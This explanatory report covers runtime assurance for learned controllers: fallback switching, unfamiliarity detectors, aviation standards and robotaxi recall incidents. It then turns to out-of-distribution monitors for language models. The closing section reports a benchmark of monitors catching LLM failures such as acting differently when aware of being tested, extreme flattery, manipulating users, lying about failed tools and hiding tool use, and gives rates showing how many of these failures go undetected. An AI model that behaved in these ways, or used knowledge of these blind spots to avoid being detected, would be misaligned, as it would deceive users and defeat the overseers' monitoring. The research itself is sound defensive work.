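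Methods that reduce false alarms can therefore cause long delays. A detector that catches half of all faulty frames and waits for three alarms in a row takes 14 frames on average to respond. At ten frames a second, that adds 21 metres of travel. Waiting for 55 alarms in a row, which limited false stops to about one per shift in the earlier example, would add more than 80 metres.

The switch must also allow for what the learned controller might do before the next check. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². Between checks, the vehicle could get 1.5 metres closer to the obstacle and increase its stopping distance to 31.1 metres. The switch therefore has to act when the obstacle is about 32.6 metres away.

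Few machines have such a simple formula. For the others, engineers can try to calculate a recoverable set in advance, but this becomes impractical for complex machines. Alternatively, the machine can simulate the fallback controller at every step and check that the controller would bring it to a state where it can safely remain, such as standing still or, for an aeroplane, circling. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and so less accurate.

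Designers also face pressure to make the system switch late. The designers of the F-16 system wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. They had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when the pilots became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

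### Two kinds of trigger

The F-16 system uses a physical trigger, which acts when the machine's state nears a safety limit. A compressibility check is an unfamiliarity trigger, which acts when the input looks unlike the training data. They catch different problems:

| Situation | Physical trigger | Unfamiliarity trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller speeds towards a clearly visible wall on an ordinary day | Acts | Stays silent |
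| Rain makes the perception network misjudge the vehicle's position | Acts in time only if it has another source of position | May act |
| Snow covers an empty road that the learned controller can handle | Stays silent | May stop the vehicle needlessly |
| The factory robot fits the wrong part without hitting anything | Stays silent | Stays silent if the part looks ordinary |

A physical trigger works whatever the cause of the dangerous movement, including goal misgeneralisation on familiar inputs. But it covers only the limits engineers have written down, and it requires the positions of the machine and the obstacles. An unfamiliarity trigger can give a warning before the machine gets near any limit, but it doesn't show whether the fallback controller can still recover.

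A safety margin and an unfamiliarity trigger work best together. A designer can allow for a position error of up to 2 metres by switching to the conventional controller 2 metres earlier. But when a perception network receives unfamiliar images, its error can be of any size, so no margin is enough. The trigger can help by raising an alarm when the error may have exceeded the margin.

By then, however, the fallback controller may also have lost the information it needs. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway with a conventional steering controller and a neural network that estimated its position and heading from a camera. When rain began 20 seconds into the run, the estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. Switching to another steering controller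 that used the same estimates would not have helped.

Shared sensors can undo most of the benefit of a fallback. Suppose the learned controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the fallback controller fails in 1% of handovers. If those failures are independent, the two controllers fail together about once in 100,000 hours. But if a blinded camera causes half of the learned controller's failures and the fallback relies on the same camera, they fail together about once in 2,000 hours.

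### From a cautious policy to a guaranteed way out

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot that used a neural network to navigate by sight, with an early version of the compressibility check. When an autoencoder indicated that the input was new, the robot switched back to a cautious policy. In familiar kinds of environment, it drove 50% faster than it would have under that policy. In new ones, it used the cautious policy to collect more training data safely.

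Driving 50% faster cuts travel time by a third, but false alarms would reduce the gain. If they put the cautious policy in charge for half the length of a familiar route, the robot would be only 20% faster overall.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the fallbacks in this line of work either suit only one application or rest on a naive assumption that they are always safe. A drone that responds to an alarm by landing, for example, might come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues also argue that Richter and Roy assume the network works perfectly in familiar conditions.

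Their own design, Fallback-Safe MPC, plans so that a way out always exists. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. At each step, the planner here makes two plans:

- The normal plan pursues the task and uses the perception network's estimates.
- The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable if the network fails, such as speed. It must lead to a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network.

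The fallback plan has to work for every disturbance and every network error within stated limits. Both plans begin with the same action, so after taking it the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan, and it does so if an alarm comes at the next step.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe. It slowed down and stayed able to land on the near side until it found a safe plan for landing on the far side, then crossed. A drone that looked for a landing plan only after its vision failed came down on the unsafe strip.

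Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine will always stay within its constraints if a fallback plan exists at the start and the network's error stays within the bound until the alarm. The detector must therefore raise the alarm no later than the first excessive error. After the alarm, the network's error no longer matters because the fallback doesn't use the network.

### Setting the alarm from recorded failures

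Sinha and colleagues set the detector's alarm threshold using test runs in which they know the machine's true position. They record the detector's score when the network's error first exceeds the bound, then use these scores to choose a threshold that makes a timely alarm likely.

The ranking argument that limited false alarms on familiar frames also limits missed failures. If the test runs contain 99 such failures, and the alarm goes off whenever a live score exceeds the fifth-lowest of their scores, the detector misses 5% of new failures under the same conditions.

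This guarantee requires examples of danger, whereas a compressibility check has the advantage of needing none. A tolerance of 10% requires at least ten recorded failures, and a tolerance of 1% at least 100. The guarantee also weakens if deployment conditions differ from test conditions. For example, test runs in rain and snow provide no guarantee about smoke, and nobody can bound the loss tightly without further assumptions.

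Sinha and colleagues tried the complete design on the simulated aircraft, which had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centre line. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and an autoencoder on the same kind of data. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs with varied weather to set the threshold and 900 more to test it.

The share of failures the detector missed stayed below the promised limit at every tolerance tested. False alarms were close to zero even at a tolerance of 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback cut short would otherwise have ended in failure.

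These are strong results for a detector based on reconstruction error, a method that performed poorly in many other tests. One difference is that Sinha and colleagues chose the threshold using the kinds of weather the aircraft would meet. They also judged the detector by whether it caught harmful errors in position rather than whether it recognised every unfamiliar image.

### Several monitors on a taxiing aircraft

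Boeing and Collins Aerospace approached the same problem with more than one source of position. According to Collins Aerospace, their demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and gave the learned component a simulated defect. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the design. A neural network estimates the position of the runway's centre line from camera images, and three conventional monitors estimate how far the aircraft has strayed from it:

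- A GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity.
- A vision monitor looks for the centre line with ordinary edge and pattern detection.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations.

The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence, and falls back on the inertial monitor only when the other two are unavailable. Small errors in acceleration add up quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

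A contingency manager then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the vehicle's stopping distance from 30 metres at 15 m/s to about 9.4 metres at half that speed. It also gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which can help the vehicle avoid an unnecessary stop on the runway.

A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, as a compressibility check does. The system uses this monitor to help decide when the aircraft can recover from a temporary slow or halt command, but uses the aircraft's predicted position on the runway to decide when to intervene.

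The team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure or false-alarm rates, so the demonstrations show that the architecture can work but not how reliable it is.

The monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor and the network both depend on camera images. The vision monitor's estimates can reset the GPS position, and either the vision or the GPS monitor can provide the inertial monitor's starting point. An unnoticed vision error could therefore spread to the other two monitors.

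Cofer asks more generally whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. This is easier for taxiing, where the aircraft can brake, than for avoiding other aircraft in the air. Cofer (2023) later reported that a formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found a case where the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

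Boeing has continued to test automated taxiing, and in 2025 it demonstrated a system on a single-engine Cessna at a NASA facility in California. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that the tests used machine learning and were part of a project with the European aviation regulator. Boeing (2025) says that pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, as they do with an autopilot in flight. Its announcement does not mention an automatic fallback controller.

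Run-time assurance has not settled how to certify such systems either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring.

### Checking the backup plan at run time

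In the original Simplex architecture, engineers must verify the fallback controller before deployment. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement, so the fallback controller can be another neural network. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.)

At each step, the learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller adds further commands meant to keep the machine safe afterwards. A trusted decision module predicts the result of the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe and leaves the machine in a state where it can safely remain, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it carries out the next command from the previously stored sequence.

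Suppose a cart is 26 metres from a barrier and moving at 10 m/s. It receives a command once a second, and braking reduces its speed by 5 m/s each second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The learned controller always proposes keeping the current speed, and the fallback controller always brakes to a stop.

| Step | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance the proposed sequence needs (m) | Command carried out |
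|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 10 | 20 | Keep speed |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 20 | Brake, from the stored sequence |
| 3 | 8.5 | 5 | 7.5 | Keep speed |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 7.5 | Brake, from the stored sequence |

The cart stops 1 metre from the barrier. Neither controller has to be correct for this to work, because the decision module always holds a sequence it has already checked. If a new check takes too long, the module uses the stored sequence. The proof requires a safe sequence at the start and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe one.

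That proof would also hold for a module that rejected every proposal. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learned controller keeps full control when each of its commands leaves some safe sequence available, the fallback controller always finds one, and the module always accepts it.

In another simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the check, but with it all of them crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The method needs an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to predict its movements in time.

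### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), from the standards organisation ASTM, turns these ideas into engineering requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM first published it in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. Under the standard, a person may act as either the untrusted controller or the fallback.

A designer must define an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold that triggers the fallback. For the braking vehicle, the outer limit is the obstacle, and the inner threshold is the point 32.6 metres before it. The space between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, choose and start a fallback, and complete the recovery.

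The designer must also work out the conditions in which the protection applies. Let *M* be all the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *R* all those in which at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Engineers must establish both before deployment. The aircraft may rely on the protection only where the two overlap, *M* ∩ *R*. If a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 15 m/s but its fallback can land safely only in winds of up to 10 m/s, the protection applies only up to 10 m/s.

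The standard deals with shared sensors by restricting the fallback to assured data. A separate component must check data before the fallback receives it, for example by comparing sensors or testing whether readings fit the aircraft's known behaviour. These checks can expose some faults, but a range check on a camera network's position estimate would not catch a wrong but plausible estimate.

The requirements also make compressibility checks harder to use as monitors. The monitor itself must be an assured function, and Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the drafting of the 2021 edition, say it must meet the same assurance level as the function it guards. The standard gives machine learning as an example of technology that can make a function hard to assure. An autoencoder is also a learned component, so a designer who used one as the only monitor would face much of the same assurance problem.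 It could more easily serve as an extra warning alongside conventional monitors.

ASTM also advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the untrusted function. A poor controller would trigger the fallback more often, and each handover carries some risk.

### Giving control back

The cart in the example switched to its stored sequence, back to the learned controller's proposal, and then to the stored sequence again. Engineers call such rapid switching chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make a ride unpleasant. ASTM advises designers to prevent it and requires them to ensure that switching causes no harmful jolts.

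A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for taking control away and a stricter one for giving it back. Suppose a detector's score alternates between 9 and 11 on successive frames. With a single threshold of 10, control changes on every frame. If the fallback takes over above 10 and gives control back only below 7, control changes once. Another approach blends the two controllers' commands as the machine nears the limit.

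Designs differ on when the learned controller may resume:

| System | When the learned controller or pilot resumes control |
|---|---|
| Black-box Simplex | As soon as a proposed sequence passes the check |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | When the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground |
| Taxiing demonstration | After a temporary slow or halt, with the training-data monitor helping to permit it |
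| Fallback-Safe MPC | Never during the same run |

ASTM requires a monitor to support returning control to the untrusted controller, but accepts that this may sometimes be impossible or undesirable. An aircraft that remains safely under the control of its fallback counts as a success.

After an unfamiliarity alarm, control can return to the learned controller only if the score is low and the machine is in a state from which the fallback controller could recover if the learned controller immediately failed again. A learned controller with memory may also need a reset, because it may still hold information from the unfamiliar frames.

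A fallback that stops the machine can also prolong the alarm. The factory robot stopped in the emergency exit will still have the same daylight and sky in view, so its detector will keep raising the alarm until someone moves the robot or the view changes. Richter and Roy's cautious policy kept their robot moving, so it could reach familiar surroundings on its own.

### What engineers can prove

Engineers can prove that a machine will stay within stated physical limits, whatever commands its learned controller sends, if four conditions hold:

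1. The machine starts in a state from which the fallback can recover.
2. The model of its motion is correct, including the limits on disturbances such as wind.
3. The estimate of its state is accurate to within a known error.
4. The switch and the fallback work as specified and act in time.

The switch allows a command only if the machine will still be able to recover afterwards. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The machine can therefore recover at every step, and since every state it can recover from is within the limits, it never breaks them. This proof does not depend on whether the inputs are familiar.

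The second and third conditions are facts about the world that a proof can't establish. If a wet road halves the vehicle's braking to 2.5 m/s², it needs 52.5 metres to stop instead of 30. A vehicle that starts its stop 30 metres from an obstacle then hits it at 10.6 m/s. If the road is dry but the sensors overestimate the distance by 5 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 7.1 m/s.

When the state estimate comes from a neural network, the evidence for the third condition is statistical. Sinha and colleagues' end-to-end guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it depends on recorded failures from the same conditions. Even 95% detection falls far short of the requirement for commercial aircraft, which Hobbs and colleagues give as less than one failure of the most serious kind per billion flight hours.

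If a perception network fails once in 1,000 hours and every missed failure causes a crash, the detector can miss at most one failure in a million to meet the requirement. Setting its threshold with the same method would take about a million recorded failures, which is one reason to give the fallback an independent source of position.

Finally, the proof covers only the limits engineers have written down. The factory robot can obey every limit on speed and distance and still fit the wrong part to a car's brakes. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine still obeys a rule that prohibits only collisions.

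## What happens when stopping is itself dangerous?

Stopping is a good fallback for a machine that stays safe once it has stopped, as a factory arm bolted to the floor usually does. If the arm's brakes lock while nobody is within reach, it can hold its position until an engineer arrives, and the delay costs only money. But if the brakes lock while the arm is pressing a worker against a bench, the worker stays trapped.

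An aeroplane in flight cannot stop. The nearest equivalent is to circle, which works only while the fuel lasts. If the plane has fuel for 40 minutes and the nearest runway is 15 minutes away, the fallback controller can keep it circling for at most 25 minutes before heading for the runway, and must also be able to land the plane.

Cars fall between these cases. A car that stops on a quiet street is usually only a nuisance, but one that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. So whether a standstill belongs to the recoverable set depends on where the car is.

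Driverless taxis are the largest deployment of the rule "if unsure, stop or ask". Neither Waymo nor its former rival Cruise has disclosed using a compressibility check to apply that rule, so their incidents are evidence about the effects of stopping or asking for help, not about how well a compressibility check detects unfamiliar inputs.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still struck the pedestrian, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, and moved about 20 feet before it stopped again.

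The following month, Cruise told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a recall report that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a side impact because it takes the car out of traffic, but a car that has run someone over should stay where it is. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind.

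Both responses are cautious, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would not have been enough to choose between them. The choice depends on how likely each situation is and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that moving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Staying still is then better whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 1 in 1,000. The software would therefore need very strong evidence of a side impact before pulling over, even if a side impact were already the most probable explanation.

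Cruise estimated that a similar collision could occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testing is unlikely to include an event that rare, but a large fleet will eventually have one. Cruise lost its California permits for deployment and for testing without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

### A blackout that overloaded the helpers

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of what followed. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a human to confirm that its choice is safe.

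The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo published no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gridlock its cars caused. The company mainly blames the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

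Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, Waymo suspended its service as city officials urged people to stay off the streets. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles.

Afterwards, Waymo began to revise the confirmation rules to suit its larger fleet. It also began sending cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures.

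Information about a power cut would also help a compressibility check. If one traffic light in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, a dark light takes about 13.3 bits to describe. With the information that nine in ten lights in the area are dark, it takes only 0.15 bits. The detector can then raise alarms only for things the power cut does not explain. This works only if the information is correct and arrives before the cars reach the junctions.

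### Why a whole fleet asks at once

Suppose a city has 500 driverless cars and 20 operators, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. The operators can clear 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour, so the operators receive about eight requests a minute. If the cars' problems are unrelated, the total will practically never reach 40 in a minute.

During a blackout, all the cars encounter dark traffic signals, and each sends a request once every five minutes. Together they send 100 requests a minute, so the backlog initially grows by 60 a minute. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the backlog levels off when about 300 cars are waiting and 200 are moving. At that point, each car drives for five minutes and then waits for seven and a half, so three-fifths of the fleet is stationary at any moment, much of it at junctions.

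To keep up, the company would need at least 50 operators, or cars that each asked for help no more than once every 12.5 minutes. Extra operators would have little to do on ordinary days. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper, and Waymo's changes should do that, but humans then check fewer decisions. If operators would have corrected one decision in 500, removing 60 requests a minute would let through about seven mistakes an hour.

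Ordinary false alarms also add to the operators' work. One false stop per eight-hour shift may be tolerable for a single robot, but the same rate across 500 cars means about one false stop a minute. These stops are spread out, unlike requests in a blackout, so a company can plan its staffing around them.

Asking for help is also slow for a fast-moving machine. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 870 metres during the 30 seconds an operator takes to answer, even with no queue. The car therefore needs something safe to do in the meantime. On a freeway, that might mean slowing down and following the traffic ahead.

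### Responses that were neither stop nor carry on

Waymo's 2026 recalls include a case in which the car detected the hazard but responded badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

A better detector would not have fixed this. Slowing down gave the taxiing aircraft's monitors more time, but a car in a flood must also stop if it still cannot confirm that the road is passable.

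Construction zones were a more persistent problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The report attributes the May incidents to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

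An unfamiliarity alarm could help with the first problem, though it might not go off, because cones and road signs are common in ordinary driving. It would do little about the second, where the software ranks two hazards in the wrong order.

Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also expanded remote assistance for cars that entered these zones. According to NHTSA, every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June.

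The closed-lane incidents continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Several cars often made the same mistake on the same day, as expected of cars running the same software. Expanding remote assistance still leaves a fleet exposed to the problem from the blackout, because cars that enter closed lanes at the same time will also need help at the same time.

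California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department acted after earlier restrictions and corrective measures had not prevented further incidents. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

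The department also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to get past police who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Rivers reports that the Waymo car went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A human driver who had never seen a traffic break could respond safely by slowing down and staying behind the police.

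Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing the remedy. The company said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An instruction to wait still applies when a van hides the officer, so a controller has to remember it. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

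Deciding when to move again can be as hard as deciding when to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after the update.

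These failures are compatible with a good overall record. Rivers reports that, according to Waymo, its robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Nearly all the miles behind such an average are ordinary driving, so the figure gives little information about how the cars behave at a roadblock.

### Keeping the fleet away from the hazard

In both the flood and the freeway cases, Waymo's immediate remedy was to narrow the conditions in which its cars could operate. After the flood, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. After the November incidents, it withdrew from freeways altogether.

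This uses the operational design domain as a fallback for the whole fleet. The company decides centrally and in advance, so no car has to recognise the hazard itself or find a safe place to stop. This works well for a forecast storm or a scheduled lane closure. Traffic breaks happen without notice, so the company can avoid them only by keeping its cars off every road where one might occur.

California has given local emergency officials a similar power, under rules that the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April. Officials can tell companies to keep their cars out of a temporary zone, and Sierra Daily News reports that any car already inside must leave. A car whose only response to something unfamiliar is to stop would be unable to comply if it had to drive past the fire or flood that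 led officials to close the area.

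## Does the idea carry over to language models?

A compressibility check needs a set of inputs that count as familiar. For a robot that works in one factory, the developer can build this set by recording the factory. A large language model learns first from much of the public internet (pretraining), then from a far smaller set of example conversations and ratings (post-training). Its developer usually tests it on even less text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) says that training in several phases makes it ambiguous what "in-distribution" means for such a model. It adds that the training data are often secret and so broad that unfamiliar text is hard to find.

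A conversation can also be new as a whole even when every part of it is familiar. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a token of ordinary conversation takes three bits to encode on average. A 1,000-token conversation then takes 3,000 bits, so its probability is 2^−3,000, and almost certainly nobody has had exactly that conversation before. A threshold on the total would mostly flag long conversations, so detectors use the average per token. But averaging hides short anomalies. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 take 12 bits each instead of three, the average rises only from 3 to 3.09.

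### Which text should count as familiar?

Pretraining text is the broadest choice, and there is some evidence for it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measures how unfamiliar a statement is by its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. At three bits per token the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The researchers checked this measure on OLMo, a family of models whose pretraining data is public. They also trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. These classifiers became less accurate as the statements became less familiar.

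But a model can fail on text that is quite ordinary by the standards of its pretraining data. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that chat models give much less complete answers when they have to avoid commas or the word "the". Under the pretrained versions of Llama and Mistral, full answers that obeyed such rules had only 1.15 and 1.51 times the perplexity of unrestricted answers, or about 0.2 and 0.6 extra bits per token. A check fitted to pretraining text would probably score them as nearly normal.

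In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) choose post-training data instead. They accept that the pretraining text may already contain examples of the failures they want to detect. They argue that a model learns which behaviour is acceptable mostly in post-training, so it is likely to go wrong in situations missing from that phase.

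A third choice is the set of conversations on which the developer tested the model and was satisfied with the result. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a similar "trusted set" of samples on which the model is known to behave normally. It then checks whether a new output comes from the same internal mechanisms as the outputs on the trusted set.

| Familiar set | Likely to flag | Likely to accept |
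|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Gibberish, very rare languages, odd encodings | An ordinary-looking request that nobody trained or tested the model to handle |
| Post-training conversations | New kinds of task, tool or language | Familiar kinds of conversation on which training failed |
| Tested conversations | Anything outside the tests, including much harmless use | Inputs similar to the tests |

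To keep a model within its tested behaviour, the natural choice is to fit the detector to the tested conversations, but this is also the most restrictive choice. If a developer tested only short questions in English, the detector should flag a long session in French, even if the model would handle it well. It could flag most of a general assistant's work. The choice is much easier for a model with one job, such as answering questions about a company's invoices.

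### A language model is already a compressor

As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, the loss that pretraining minimises, usually called the log-loss or cross-entropy, is an average code length. For a text with *N* tokens, it is

−(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested how far this ability extends beyond text. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. For comparison, they trained small models on Wikipedia alone. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model.

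| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla (43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech) than its results table does. On either set of figures, Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC.

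The small model would make the better detector here. Its code more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, which clearly set them apart from Wikipedia. Chinchilla's code also needed more bits for both than for Wikipedia, but the difference was smaller. Speech took two and a half times as many bits as Wikipedia with Chinchilla, and thirteen times as many with the small model. An autoencoder with too large a latent space has a similar fault, since it can also encode unfamiliar inputs too well.

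Chinchilla did this by learning patterns from earlier in each sample, without any change to its parameters. Delétang and colleagues found that most compression rates improved quickly as the sample grew longer. Høst-Madsen and colleagues could stop their coder from adapting by freezing it, but a language model with frozen parameters still adapts to its input. If a user spends an hour describing the rules of an invented game, each new rule takes fewer bits to encode, and the average code length falls while the conversation moves further from anything the developer tested.

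A detector for a language model should therefore be a narrower compressor than the model it monitors. Developers can make one by fitting a second model to the inputs chosen as familiar, or by measuring how far a new input is from those inputs in a model's activations.

### Detection on a model with one job

Hofmann and colleagues tested both kinds of score on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The unfamiliar inputs were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from a range of other publications, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. The perplexity of the model's summaries had an average AUROC of 0.64. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles it was 0.42, worse than guessing.

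One possible reason is that a bad summary can be highly predictable. Hofmann and colleagues mention an earlier finding that a model trained on BBC articles often outputs "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. A stock sentence like that may well have a short code.

Distances in the model's activations worked much better. A common method averages the activations over all the input's tokens and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the result from the training average. It had a mean AUROC of 0.88, but only 0.69 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

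Averaging loses information here too. Suppose each token has two activations, and every familiar text has tokens at (1,1) and (−1,−1), while an unfamiliar text has tokens at (1,−1) and (−1,1). Both kinds of text average to (0,0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Hofmann and colleagues' own method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to give more weight before averaging. It raised the mean AUROC to 0.99 and the AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail articles to 0.97.

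On an English-to-French translator, AP-OOD had a mean AUROC of only 0.75 using the input's activations and 0.77 using the output's. Perplexity scored 0.72, slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance on the output's activations. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has few correct translations, so uncertainty in a translator probably indicates a problem. A summariser can be uncertain simply because an article has many good summaries. Open-ended conversation also allows many good replies, which is a reason not to rely on text likelihood alone for a chatbot.

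### Detection on general assistants

Feng and colleagues built the most direct test for general assistants. It's hard to find failures that are new to an existing safety system, since its developers have trained it on so many. So the researchers trained their own monitors on about 85,000 conversations and kept seven kinds of failure for testing only.

The researchers started with a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They scored a conversation's unfamiliarity in two ways, by its perplexity under a model fitted to the safe training conversations and by the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from its activations on those same conversations. They then added a multiple of the unfamiliarity score to the guard model's score. To avoid using any of the test failures, they chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of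 familiar unsafe conversations.

The table shows the percentage of failures that the monitors caught when 1% of familiar, safe conversations raised an alarm. The underlying model was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With activation distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning harm while aware of being tested | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
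| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The seventh kind consists of deliberately disguised requests, and familiarity checks catch some of these that safety classifiers miss but still let many through.

Feng and colleagues report that adding both scores raised average detection from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include familiar unsafe conversations, and the guard model already caught about 91% of these. Averaged over only the seven unfamiliar kinds of unsafe conversation, detection rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best monitor still missed about three in five.

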